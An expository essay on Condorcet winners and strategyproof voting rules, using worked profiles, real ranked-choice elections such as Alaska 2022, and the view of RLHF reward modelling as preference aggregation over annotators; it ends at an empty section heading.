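# Condorcet winners and resistance to strategy when preferences are partial and strategic

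## Rankings, majority comparisons and an example with eleven voters

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The standard example is an election with several candidates, but the theory also applies to a committee choosing a policy, and researchers now apply it to how companies train AI models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. When there are only two options, majority rule has virtually every desirable property (Brandt, Dong and Peters 2024, *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*), but difficulties arise when there are three or more.

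Much of the theory concerns two properties of voting rules. A rule meets the Condorcet criterion, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, if it elects the option that beats every other in majority comparisons whenever such an option exists. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get an outcome she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. With three or more options and no restriction on what people may prefer, no reasonable rule has both properties. In practice, many people also rank only some of the options. When voters may do this and may also misreport, should the designer of a rule guarantee that it elects the majority's choice, or that no voter gains by misreporting?

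### Options, profiles and margins

An option is anything that can be chosen, such as a candidate, a policy or a response from an AI model. A voter is anyone whose preferences the rule combines, and a voter whose labels help train an AI model is called an annotator. Each voter has a ranking of the options, where "xyz" means x first, y second and z third. A profile is the list of all voters' rankings. The sincere profile contains their true rankings, and the reported profile contains the rankings they submit, which may differ. A rule takes the reported profile and returns a winner, or sometimes a probability of winning for each option.

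The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A Condorcet winner is an option with a positive margin against every other option. A profile has at most one, since two options cannot both beat each other, and it may have none. For example, if three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, then two of them prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although each voter's own ranking is consistent. Voting theorists call this pattern a majority cycle. Even very lopsided cycles are possible, because a theorem of McGarvey from 1953, which Brandt and colleagues restate, shows that every pattern of margins arises from some profile, provided that the margins are all odd or all even.

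### One profile under five rules

Eleven voters have the following sincere rankings of three options.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | y | x | z |
| 4 | z | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | z |

Six voters prefer x to y and five prefer y to x, so x has a margin of 1 over y. Seven prefer x to z and four prefer z to x, a margin of 3. Option x is the Condorcet winner, then, although only two voters put it first. (Option y also beats z by 7 to 4.)

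Whether x is elected depends on the rule. Plurality elects the option with the most first places. Instant-runoff, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, removes the option with the fewest first places, transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining choice, and repeats until one option has a majority. The Borda rule gives an option one point for each option below it on each ballot and elects the option with the highest total. Minimax elects the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. Random dictatorship draws one voter at random and elects her first choice.

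| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | y 5, z 4, x 2 | y |
| Instant-runoff | x goes out with 2; then y 7, z 4 | y |
| Borda | x 13, y 12, z 8 | x |
| Minimax | worst defeat: x none, y by 1, z by 3 | x |
| Random dictatorship | one ballot drawn from eleven | y 5/11, z 4/11, x 2/11 |

Plurality and instant-runoff both fail to elect x because neither rule uses the second places that nine voters give x before x has lost. Random dictatorship makes x, the Condorcet winner, the least likely of the three to win, and gives z, which loses both of its comparisons, a better than one in three chance. Voters' motives to misreport also depend on the rule. Under plurality, the four voters who rank z first could have elected x, their second choice, by ranking it first. Under minimax, the five who rank y first could gain by moving x down.

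Minimax is a Condorcet-consistent rule, meaning that it elects the Condorcet winner in every profile that has one. It does so because a Condorcet winner has no defeats. Brandt and colleagues, who call the rule maximin, show that with exactly three options it picks the same winners as several better-known rules, including ranked pairs, beat path and Kemeny's rule, so it can represent all of them in three-option examples.

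The Borda rule is not Condorcet-consistent, and its choice of x above depends partly on the numbers in that example. An option's Borda points increase with the sum of its margins. A Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so it always scores above the average (11 in the example), as Brandt and colleagues note, but another option can score higher. If three voters rank abc and two rank bca, option a beats both b and c by 3 to 2 and is the Condorcet winner. But b wins under Borda, with 7 points to 6 for a and 2 for c, because b is never last and a is last on two ballots.

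Alaska's first instant-runoff election, held in August 2022 to fill a seat in the US House of Representatives, had the same structure as the eleven-voter example. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, worked out the counts from the state's ballot data. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had 75,799 first places, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich had 58,973 and 53,810. Begich was therefore eliminated first, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But more voters ranked Begich above Peltola than below her, by 87,859 to 79,451, and he led Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Begich corresponds to x in the example, Peltola to y and Palin to z. Such cases are rare. Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only one other documented American election in which instant-runoff failed to elect a Condorcet winner, the 2009 mayoral race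 in Burlington, Vermont.

### Truncated rankings in elections

The Alaskan figures need some care because voters did not have to rank every candidate, and 56,309 of the 188,582 voters, about 30 per cent, named only one. A partial ballot leaves some pairs of options uncompared. In elections this is usually due to truncation, where a voter ranks her top options and leaves the rest blank. The usual convention is to treat her as preferring every option she ranked to every option she did not.

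*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026), working from the same election's cast vote records, states that a majority of voters preferred Begich to Peltola. By Graham-Squire and McCune's counts, this is true only among voters whose ballots compare the two. The 87,859 who ranked Begich higher were 46.6 per cent of everyone who voted. Another 21,272 voters, more than twice Begich's margin of 8,408, ranked only Palin, so their preference between Begich and Peltola is unknown. Begich is the Condorcet winner of the reported profile, but the ballots do not show whether he would also be the Condorcet winner if everyone had given a full ranking.

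Real ranked elections outside Alaska also have many partial ballots, apart from a handful in the Australian state of Victoria, according to *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026). In the Scottish elections studied in *New fairness criteria for truncated ballots in multi-winner ranked-choice elections* (2024), about 14.0 per cent of ballots rank one candidate and 13.2 per cent rank them all. Some ballot papers don't have room for a complete ranking. New York City's 2025 Democratic mayoral primary had eleven candidates, but voters could rank only five. FairVote, a group that campaigns for ranked voting, analysed the official ballot records in *New York City cast vote record* and found that voters ranked 3.5 candidates on average, with 48 per cent using all five places and 22 per cent ranking just one candidate.

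The blanks are not random either. Among New Yorkers who ranked the eventual winner, Zohran Mamdani, first, 91 per cent also ranked someone else, compared with 55 per cent of those who ranked Andrew Cuomo first. FairVote suggests that Cuomo's campaign contributed to this (he ranked no other candidate on his own ballot) and that supporters of a front-runner may see no need for a backup. Because the missing comparisons came disproportionately from Cuomo's supporters, they can't safely be filled in by assuming that voters who left blanks have the same preferences as those who didn't.

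Definitions that agree on complete rankings can also differ when voters truncate their rankings. Minimax usually measures how bad a defeat is by its margin, but *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) records an alternative version that counts only the voters on the winning side. Suppose that among 100 voters, option p loses one comparison by 40 to 10, with 50 voters leaving the pair uncompared, and option q loses another by 55 to 45. The defeat of p is worse by margin (30 against 10), but the defeat of q is worse by opposing votes (55 against 40). If every voter ranks every option, the two measures always order defeats the same way, because each additional opponent means one fewer supporter. Minimax here means the version that uses margins.

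### Scattered comparisons from annotators

The partial preferences used to improve AI models look different. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve the company's models. Annotators doing such work typically compare two responses at a time and aren't asked to rank everything the model could have written.

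An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and marks the one she prefers. Developers use many such marks to train a reward model, which tends to give higher numbers to the responses people prefer. The reward model is often a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that returns a single number. They then train the language model itself to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

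The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in full. If r(x) is the reward of response x, the model puts the probability that an annotator prefers x to y at

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))),

and training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as x's lead grows. Only differences between rewards matter, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing.

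When annotators disagree, this procedure amounts to a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues analyse the ideal case, in which developers know the true share of annotators on each side of every comparison and can give every response whatever reward fits best. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Since the predicted rate rises with the reward, the rewards must rank the responses by actual win rate, which is also the order of their Borda scores. For the eleven voters, if every pair has equal weight and the rewards sum to zero, the best fit is about 0.25 for x, 0.12 for y and −0.37 for z. The predicted chance that x beats y is then 53 per cent (the true share is 6/11, or 55 per cent), and the predicted chance that x beats z is 65 per cent (the true share is 7/11, or 64 per cent). Neither prediction is exact, but their average is 59 per cent,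 which equals x's 13 Borda points out of a possible 22.

A small change in how developers prepare the data produces a different rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce each comparison to a single label by majority vote before fitting, so a 6-to-5 split counts the same as an 11-to-0 split. The fit then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. A Condorcet winner wins all of its contests, so it ranks first. On the five-voter profile above, in which three voters rank abc and two rank bca, this step would move the top reward from b to a. Probably few engineers who take the majority label see it as a choice between Borda and Condorcet. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues more generally that training objectives act as aggregation rules, often without anyone examining them as rules. *A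 Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling comparisons from people with different preferences can give them reasons to misreport.

Actual data fall well short of the ideal case. A prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible responses, and a small group of annotators compares only a few of them. The reward model has to generalise from these comparisons to other responses, prompts and users. Unlike a truncated ballot, an annotator's few comparisons may not even identify their favourite response.

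Collecting more comparisons would not fully fix this if developers keep only the totals for each pair. Suppose that in the eleven-voter profile one of the five yxz voters switches to xyz, and one of the four zxy voters switches to zyx. The two changes cancel in the comparison of x with y and affect no other pair, so the counts are still 6 to 5, 7 to 4 and 7 to 4, and Borda and minimax give the same results as before. But y now has four first places instead of five, x has three instead of two, and z still has four. Plurality therefore gives a tie between y and z, and under random dictatorship y's chance falls from 5/11 to 4/11 while x's rises from 2/11 to 3/11. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that no method using only pairwise frequencies can carry out random dictatorship, because profiles with identical frequencies can have different shares of first choices.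 To use that rule, developers would have to ask each annotator for a favourite among all the responses.

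## The Condorcet criterion and the case for it

The Condorcet criterion requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner, and only that option, whenever one exists. It doesn't constrain the rule in other profiles, so rules that meet it can disagree when majorities form a cycle.

### Neighbouring criteria

An option that more than half of the voters rank first is always the Condorcet winner, because those voters prefer it to every rival. A Condorcet-consistent rule therefore elects a majority's first choice whenever there is one. Some rules that are not Condorcet-consistent also do this. Plurality and instant-runoff both elect any option with more than half of the first places, but neither elects x, the Condorcet winner, in the eleven-voter example. The Borda rule does not even guarantee that a majority's first choice wins. In the earlier profile of three abc and two bca ballots, it elects b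 although a majority ranks a first.

The Smith criterion is stricter than Condorcet's. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the Smith set as the smallest non-empty set of options that each beat every option outside the set. A rule meets the Smith criterion if it always elects a member of this set. A Condorcet winner forms a Smith set by itself, so any rule that meets the Smith criterion also meets Condorcet's. The two criteria differ when the top options beat one another in a cycle. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes a 2021 Minneapolis council race in which Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. All three beat both of the other candidates by more than 2,000. Because there was no Condorcet winner, Condorcet's criterion allows any of the five to be elected,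 while the Smith criterion excludes the last two.

With three options and no ties, the Smith set contains either one option or all three, so the Condorcet and Smith criteria coincide. With four options, minimax can violate the Smith criterion. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 5 votes, and all three beat d by 1 vote. Minimax elects d because its worst defeat is the smallest, even though d loses every comparison.

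Neither criterion requires majorities to rank all the options consistently. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) give an example with four responses from a language model. One response beats the others with 53, 52 and 51 per cent support, and the other three form a cycle. The first response is a Condorcet winner, but no ranking of all four agrees with every majority. They also prove that, without ties, a developer can find rewards that agree with every majority only if there are no cycles.

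### From two options to many

The main argument for the criterion starts with choices between two options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule for such choices that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. A rule is anonymous if it doesn't matter which voter cast which ballot, neutral if it treats the options alike, and positively responsive if an option that is winning or tied wins outright when a voter switches to it.

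Holliday and Pacuit (2023) sketch the proof in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*. Suppose that seven voters prefer x to y and four prefer y to x, but a rule with the three properties elects y. By anonymity and neutrality, the rule must elect x when the numbers are reversed, with four for x and seven for y. But the same numbers result if three of x's original supporters switch to y. Since y was already winning, by positive responsiveness y must then win alone. This contradicts x's election, so the rule cannot have elected y in the original case. If the numbers are equal, anonymity and neutrality force a tie.

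The other premise is that a losing option should not overturn a majority's verdict. Holliday and Pacuit call their version immunity to spoilers. If *a* would win without *b* in the race and beats *b* head to head, then *a* should still win when *b* runs, unless *b* wins. The 2022 Alaska election violated this condition, because on the reported ballots Begich would have beaten Peltola if Palin, who lost, had not run.

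These premises imply the Condorcet criterion for any rule that always elects exactly one option. Suppose x beats both y and z, but the rule elects y. Without z, majority rule would elect x, and x also beats z, so z is a spoiler, which the premises forbid. The same reasoning rules out electing z, so x must win. With four options, removing any rival of x leaves three, among which x wins by the argument above. Since x also beats the removed rival, immunity to spoilers makes x win among all four. The same step extends the result to any number of options.

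Some writers use a stronger premise, that removing losing options should never change the winner. Grofman, in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, observes that the winner must then beat each rival in a straight majority vote, because all the other options could be removed. In a cycle no option does this, so no rule can satisfy the premise on all profiles. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, show that for profiles of strict rankings that have a Condorcet winner, electing that winner is the only rule that meets this premise together with versions of May's conditions. No rule meets them all on domains more than slightly larger.

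Immunity to spoilers is less demanding, and minimax satisfies it with any number of options, even when there are cycles. Holliday and Pacuit combine this immunity with May's conditions and a few others, chiefly that adding a voter who ranks a winning option first should not make that option lose. They prove that with three options, any rule meeting all these conditions must choose among the minimax winners. So the argument from pairs may extend to cycles, although it needs more premises there.

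### Stability and finding the best option

A Condorcet winner is also stable, in the sense that no majority would prefer to replace it with another option. Grofman discusses committees that vote on options two at a time, with the winner of each vote facing the next option. If members vote sincerely, a Condorcet winner wins whatever order the options come up in. If three members instead have the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda chooses the outcome.

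Liu and colleagues describe the same property using a game in which two players each name a response and want more people to prefer theirs. If there are no ties, the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes only when there is a Condorcet winner, and both players then name that winner. Some methods of training language models use this game. How much stability matters depends on whether the group can reopen its decision. A committee can often do so at its next meeting, but a city that has elected a mayor for four years usually can't.

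Condorcet himself supposed that one option really is best for society and that voters try to identify it but sometimes make mistakes. He thought the option that beats all the others is the most likely to be the best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, replies that this is not strictly true, because the Borda rule sometimes gives a better estimate.

The profile with three abc voters and two bca voters is such a case. Suppose all six rankings are equally likely to be correct, and each voter judges each pair correctly with probability p, above one half and independently of everything else. Of the fifteen pairwise judgements in the five ballots, eleven agree with the ranking abc, ten with bac, nine with bca and six with acb. The most likely ranking is therefore abc. But the probability that b is best is the sum of the probabilities of bac and bca, while the probability that a is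 best is the sum for abc and acb. If p is 0.55, b is best with probability 44 per cent and a with probability 40 per cent. If p is 0.7, the probabilities are 37 per cent for b and 62 per cent for a. They are equal at about p = 0.59. When voters are unreliable, the unanimous judgement that b is better than c outweighs the 3-to-2 judgement that a is better than b.

Young credits Condorcet with a correct method for finding the most likely ranking. Under the assumptions above, this method is Kemeny's rule, which selects the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgements. A Condorcet winner always comes first in that ranking, since moving it up past any rival adds more agreements than it removes. The estimation argument therefore supports the criterion if voters are fairly reliable, or if the aim is to get the whole ranking right. It does not apply when people differ only in taste, because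 then there is no correct answer to estimate.

### Objections and replies

Critics of majority rule object that it lets a lukewarm majority defeat an intense minority. If 51 voters slightly prefer x and the other 49 would suffer badly if x won, x still wins. Defenders usually reply that rankings don't record intensity, so a rule that uses only rankings can't distinguish this case from one in which the 51 care more. Plurality, instant-runoff and Borda would also elect x. The objection therefore counts against ranked ballots in general and, when there are two options, gives no reason to prefer one of these rules to another.

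With more options, a defender of Borda can treat the number of places between two options on a ballot as a rough sign of intensity. On a related idea, Horan and colleagues accept that people who strongly dislike an unavailable option may differ from others in a way that matters socially, but they reply only that such cases also cast doubt on neutrality. This reply seems rather thin. A better one is that the number of places depends on who else is running. If three minor candidates enter and a voter ranks them all between x and y, x's lead over y on her ballot rises from one Borda point to four, though she feels the same about both.

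Donald Saari, a mathematician who defends the Borda rule, objects to how the Condorcet criterion treats cycles. Three voters with the rankings abc, bca and cab put each option first once, second once and last once. Saari argues that their ballots cancel out, so adding them should not change the result. But adding them can change the Condorcet winner. If two voters rank bac and one ranks abc, b is the Condorcet winner. If six more voters then join, forming two copies of the cycle, a beats both b and c by 5 to 4 and becomes the Condorcet winner. Under the Borda rule, the new ballots give each option six points, so b still wins.

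Defenders of the criterion can reply that four of the six new voters prefer a to b, so the six are not neutral between them. If c withdrew, a would beat b by 5 to 4 under any of the rules discussed so far except random dictatorship. The Borda rule elects b only because c, which loses, is on the ballot. Horan and colleagues make this objection to every rule that gives points for positions, with more points for each higher place, and cite a seven-voter profile from Peter Fishburn.

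| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | y | x | z |
| 2 | x | z | y |
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 1 | z | y | x |

Options x and y each have three first places, but x has three second places and y has two. So x scores higher than y whatever the exact points, and x wins. If z drops out, y beats x by 4 to 3. Anyone who agrees with Saari that cycles cancel must accept reversals of this kind. People disagree about whether accepting them is worse than giving up cancellation, and calculation can't settle that.

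Critics also find it odd to elect a Condorcet winner whom very few voters, or none, rank first. Begich had the fewest first places of the three Alaskan candidates. If three voters have the rankings axbc, bxca and cxab, option x beats each of the others by 2 to 1, although nobody ranks it first.

One reply draws on Grofman, who writes that successive elimination tends to "favor extremists at the expense of moderates" because it removes widely acceptable options before their lower placings count. The number of first places an option receives also depends on which other options are on the list. In one of his committees, two members rank pxyz, one ranks zxyp and two rank yzxp. Option x has no first places and is eliminated immediately. Without p, which also loses, x would have had two first places and won. A low count of first places may therefore mean only that a similar option is in the race.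 Still, the criterion gives second and third places the same weight in a comparison as first places, even though voters may have thought less carefully about their lower choices.

### How often a Condorcet winner exists

In political elections there is nearly always a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić checked four collections of ranked ballots.

| Data | Number examined | With a Condorcet winner | Mean number of options | Mean number of voters |
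|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils, 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

The American figures include 28 officer elections at the American Psychological Association, and the two means for the online polls cover only the polls that have a Condorcet winner. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports a similar figure for political elections, with no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171 ranked-choice elections. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports that Gehrlein and Lepelley reviewed 37 empirical studies published between 1955 and 2009 and concluded that majority cycles are possible but probably not widespread. All these counts describe reported ballots, many of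 them partial, so they don't establish how often the sincere profile had a Condorcet winner.

Outside politics, Condorcet winners are less common and their frequency varies more. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), whose data include sporting results as well as votes, finds one in 86 per cent of cases overall but in only 37 per cent of city rankings. In another 28 per cent of the city rankings, some option loses no comparison but ties at least one, so not all the cases without a Condorcet winner are cycles. Ties are more likely with few voters, which may also explain part of the shortfall in the online polls.

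Even when a Condorcet winner exists, the choice of voting rule often makes no difference. According to *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023), instant-runoff almost always elected the Condorcet winner in American political elections, so a rule guaranteed to elect that candidate would have changed very few results.

### Many responses and few annotators

Liu and colleagues reach a very different conclusion about language models. They consider a fixed number m of annotators, at least three, and let the number n of responses grow without limit. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists then falls towards zero at the rate

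n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three annotators this is 1/√n, with five it is n^(−2/3), and with any even number it is 1/n.

The case of three annotators with random rankings shows where the rate comes from. Response x is the Condorcet winner only if no rival is above it on two of the three lists. If x is in about kth place on each list, then around k²/n rivals will be above it on any given pair of lists, so x is likely to win only if k is not much larger than √n. The chance that x is in the top √n places on all three lists is about (1/√n)³, or n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the probability that there is a Condorcet winner is about n × n^(−3/2), or 1/√n.

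The theorem covers more than purely random rankings. It assumes that each annotator has a complete strict ranking, drawn independently from what the paper calls a Luce model. In this model, every response has a positive weight. An annotator picks her first choice at random with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks her second choice the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. The weights can differ, but they must stay between two fixed positive bounds as the number of responses grows. The conclusion also holds if some annotators have arbitrary rankings, provided that more than half follow the model.

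The bound on the weights looks like the least realistic assumption for many prompts. Suppose one response has weight 100 and all the others have weight 1. An annotator ranks it first half the time against 100 others, but only about 1 per cent of the time against 10,000. This could be right for poems, where a longer list probably contains more poems that she likes better. It is wrong for a sum with one correct answer, because an annotator who recognises that answer will prefer it however many wrong ones she sees, which would make it the Condorcet winner for any n.

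Election data also conflict with the simplest version of the model, in which all weights are equal. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* notes that with seven options, this version produces a Condorcet winner with a probability of only 63 per cent. The Scottish elections average seven candidates, and 98.7 per cent of the elections had a Condorcet winner. Voters' preferences resemble one another much more than random rankings do, and annotators' preferences may as well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are often unrealistic and that annotators typically rank only a few responses. They tested their rate on simulated rankings, so whether it describes real annotators remains open.

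Simulations under various assumptions, which *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* summarises, generally find that Condorcet winners become rarer as options are added, though the rate is less certain. Nearly all political elections have a Condorcet winner, but this is weak evidence that one exists among all the responses a language model could give, because elections have few options and many voters, and the reverse is true for language models.

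## What it means for a rule to resist strategy

A Condorcet-consistent rule elects the Condorcet winner of the reported profile, but voters may have reasons to misreport their rankings. *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory* (Lederer, 2023) quotes Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted the Borda rule in the eighteenth century, as saying that his method was "only intended for the honest men". Strategy-resistance is the family of properties that limit what voters can gain by misreporting, and strategyproofness is the strictest of them for single voters.

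### Strategyproofness

Let f be a rule that returns one winner, and write f(P) for its winner at profile P. The rule is strategyproof if, for every profile P, every voter i and every profile P′ that differs from P only in i's ranking, i's ranking in P does not place f(P′) above f(P). Voter i's ranking in P is her true one, but the other rankings can be anything. Honesty must therefore be a best response whatever ballots the others cast. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) points out that this must hold even if she knows exactly what everyone else prefers.

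A rule is not strategyproof if even one voter can gain by misreporting at even one profile. In the eleven-voter profile (five yxz, four zxy, two xyz), x wins under the Borda rule with 13 points to y's 12. Suppose ties go to the option later in the alphabet. If one yxz voter reports yzx instead, x falls to 12 points and y wins the tie, which she prefers, so the Borda rule is not strategyproof. Under minimax, no single voter can gain at this profile, though one can at others. If one yxz voter moves x to the bottom here, x still beats z by 6 to 5, and it takes two such voters together to elect y.

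### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that almost no rule resists strategy. More precisely, any rule that selects a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance is manipulable, guarantees one particular voter her favourite among the options that can win, or can elect at most two options (Gibbard 1977, *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*).

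The theorem assumes that voters may have any ranking and that at least three options can win. With only two options, majority rule is strategyproof, because a voter can misreport only by voting for the option they like less. Replacing rankings with grades doesn't avoid the problem, since Gibbard's 1973 result also covers systems in which voters grade the candidates, according to Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem*.

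Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a short proof. Take a strategyproof rule that can elect any of the options. Suppose a wins, and one voter then changes her ballot without moving any option from below a to above it. If b now won, her old ranking must have placed a above b, or she would have gained by the change. But then her new ranking also places a above b, so a voter whose true ranking was the new one would gain by submitting the old one. So a still wins. Applying this one ballot at a time shows that a winner still wins after any number of voters change their ballots, as long as none of them moves an option from below the winner to above it. An option ranked first by everyone must therefore win, because the rule elects it at some profile, and raising it to the top of every ballot moves no option above it.

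The next step starts with a profile in which everyone ranks a first and b last, then moves b to the top of one ballot at a time. The winner is a at the start and b at the end, so it changes from a to b at some voter n. With three options, the rest of the proof uses six profiles.

| Profile | Voters before n | Voter n | Voters after n | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bac | abc | acb | a |
| 2 | bac | bac | acb | b |
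| 3 | bca | bac | cab | b |
| 4 | bca | abc | cab | a |
| 5 | cba | acb | cab | a |
| 6 | cba | acb | cba | a |

Profiles 1 and 2 come just before and just after n moves b up. In profile 3, b has lost no ground since profile 2, so it still wins. Profile 4 differs from profile 3 only in that n has swapped a and b, so c cannot win there. b cannot win either, because it would lose no ground in a move from profile 4 to profile 1, where a wins. So a wins profile 4, and it also wins profile 5 because it loses no ground between the two. In profile 6 the later voters have swapped a and b, so again only a or b can win. If b won, it would still win after n moved c to the top of her ballot, but everyone would then rank c first, so b cannot win. Therefore a wins profile 6, where every voter except n ranks it last.

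We can turn profile 6 into any profile in which n ranks a first without moving a below any option it was above in any voter's ranking, so a wins whenever n ranks it first. By the same reasoning, every option has such a voter. It must be the same voter for all of them, because otherwise two voters could rank different options first and both options would have to win. The argument needs the third option, c, because without it we could not rule out b in profile 6.

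### Allowing chance

A rule that uses chance returns a lottery, which gives each option a probability of winning. To compare lotteries, Gibbard's 1977 paper assigns each voter utilities, numbers for how much she values each option, and assumes that she wants the highest expected utility. A rule is strategyproof in his sense if a misreport never raises a voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit her true ranking. Equivalently, a misreport never raises her chance of getting her first choice, or one of her top two, or one of her top three, and so on. Economists call this comparison stochastic dominance.

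Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or can elect only one of two fixed options. One of his examples draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. For the eleven voters, it elects x, the Condorcet winner, with probability 2/3 and y with probability 1/3, whereas random dictatorship elects x with probability only 2/11. But with m options, a Condorcet winner is in the drawn pair with probability only 2/m, or 10 per cent with twenty options. The draw may also produce two options that every voter likes less than some other option.

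Ex post efficiency excludes such results by requiring that a rule never elect an option that every voter ranks below the same other option. With at least three options, a rule that is strategyproof and ex post efficient must be a mixture of dictatorships, a corollary that Gibbard credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, it must be random dictatorship, in which each voter has the same chance of being the dictator.

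Gibbard's theorem applies to strict rankings. If voters may express indifference, a dictator can leave a tie for someone else to break, so more rules are strategyproof. This adds little, since any such rule must still be a mixture of the same simple rules whenever nobody is indifferent. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to ballots with ties is both efficient in its choice of lotteries and strategyproof, even in a much weaker sense.

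### Weaker forms for sets of winners

Some rules return a set of possible winners and leave the final choice to a tie-break, such as a lottery or a chairperson's decision. If a voter ranks a over b over c, that ranking doesn't show whether they prefer {a, c} to {b}, so defining strategyproofness for these rules requires an assumption about how voters compare sets.

Kelly's version, from 1977, assumes very little. A voter prefers a set X to a different set Y only if she likes every option in X at least as much as every option in Y. A rule is Kelly-strategyproof if no misreport ever gives her a set she prefers in this sense. More sets can be compared under a version named after Fishburn. She prefers X to Y if she likes every option that X adds better than everything in Y, and everything in X better than every option it drops. A voter with the ranking abc then prefers {a, b} to {a, b, c}, two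 sets that can't be compared under Kelly's version. Pessimistic voters compare sets by their worst members, and optimistic voters by their best.

These versions disagree even in the simplest cycle. Three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, and the rule returns the Smith set, {a, b, c}. If the first voter reports bac instead, b beats both rivals by 2 to 1 and wins alone. If she is a pessimist, she gains, because her worst possible result improves from c to b. Neither Kelly's nor Fishburn's version counts this as a gain, because she has given up the chance of a.

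According to Lederer's thesis, the rule that returns the Smith set is strategyproof under both Kelly's and Fishburn's definitions, while plurality, Borda and Copeland fail even Kelly's. The Smith set rule passes partly because the sets it returns can be large, and whoever breaks the tie may then have most of the power. Stronger requirements lead to impossibility results like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such as one by Duggan and Schwartz (2000) that Lederer cites.

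### Weaker forms for lotteries

Suppose the rule in the last example breaks ties by an even draw. The first voter's misreport then replaces a one-third chance of each option with b for certain. If she values a, b and c at 1, 0.8 and 0, her expected utility rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If she values b at only 0.2, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Under Gibbard's definition, the misreport is a manipulation because she gains for at least one set of utilities that fits her ranking. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) studies a weaker property, under which a misreport is a manipulation only if the voter gains for every such set. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and otherwise draws evenly from all the options, is strategyproof in this weak sense.

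The weak property also permits some manipulations that most people would want to rule out. Brandt and Lederer prove that it holds for any rule that chooses each option with probability proportional to the number of voters who rank it first, raised to a fixed power. In one example, the power is ten and, of eleven voters, five rank x first, five rank y first, and one ranks z first, x second and y third. If this last voter is honest, x and y each win with a probability of almost one half, and z wins about once in 20 million draws. If she ranks x first instead, the probability that x wins rises to 86 per cent. She gains unless her preference for x over y is tiny compared with her preference for z over x. But this isn't a manipulation under the weak property, because she gives up the tiny chance that z wins.

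Other definitions lie between the strong and weak forms. Under pairwise comparison, a voter prefers one lottery to another if the first is more likely to give her the better outcome. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) has the designer specify which utility scales matter. One of his rules elects any option that a majority ranks first, and otherwise picks at random, with equal chances, among the options that at least one voter ranks first. With three options, no voter can gain by misreporting under this rule if she prefers her first choice to her second by at least as much as her second to her third. This guarantee does not cover voters who like their top two options almost equally.

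### Small gains, beliefs and large electorates

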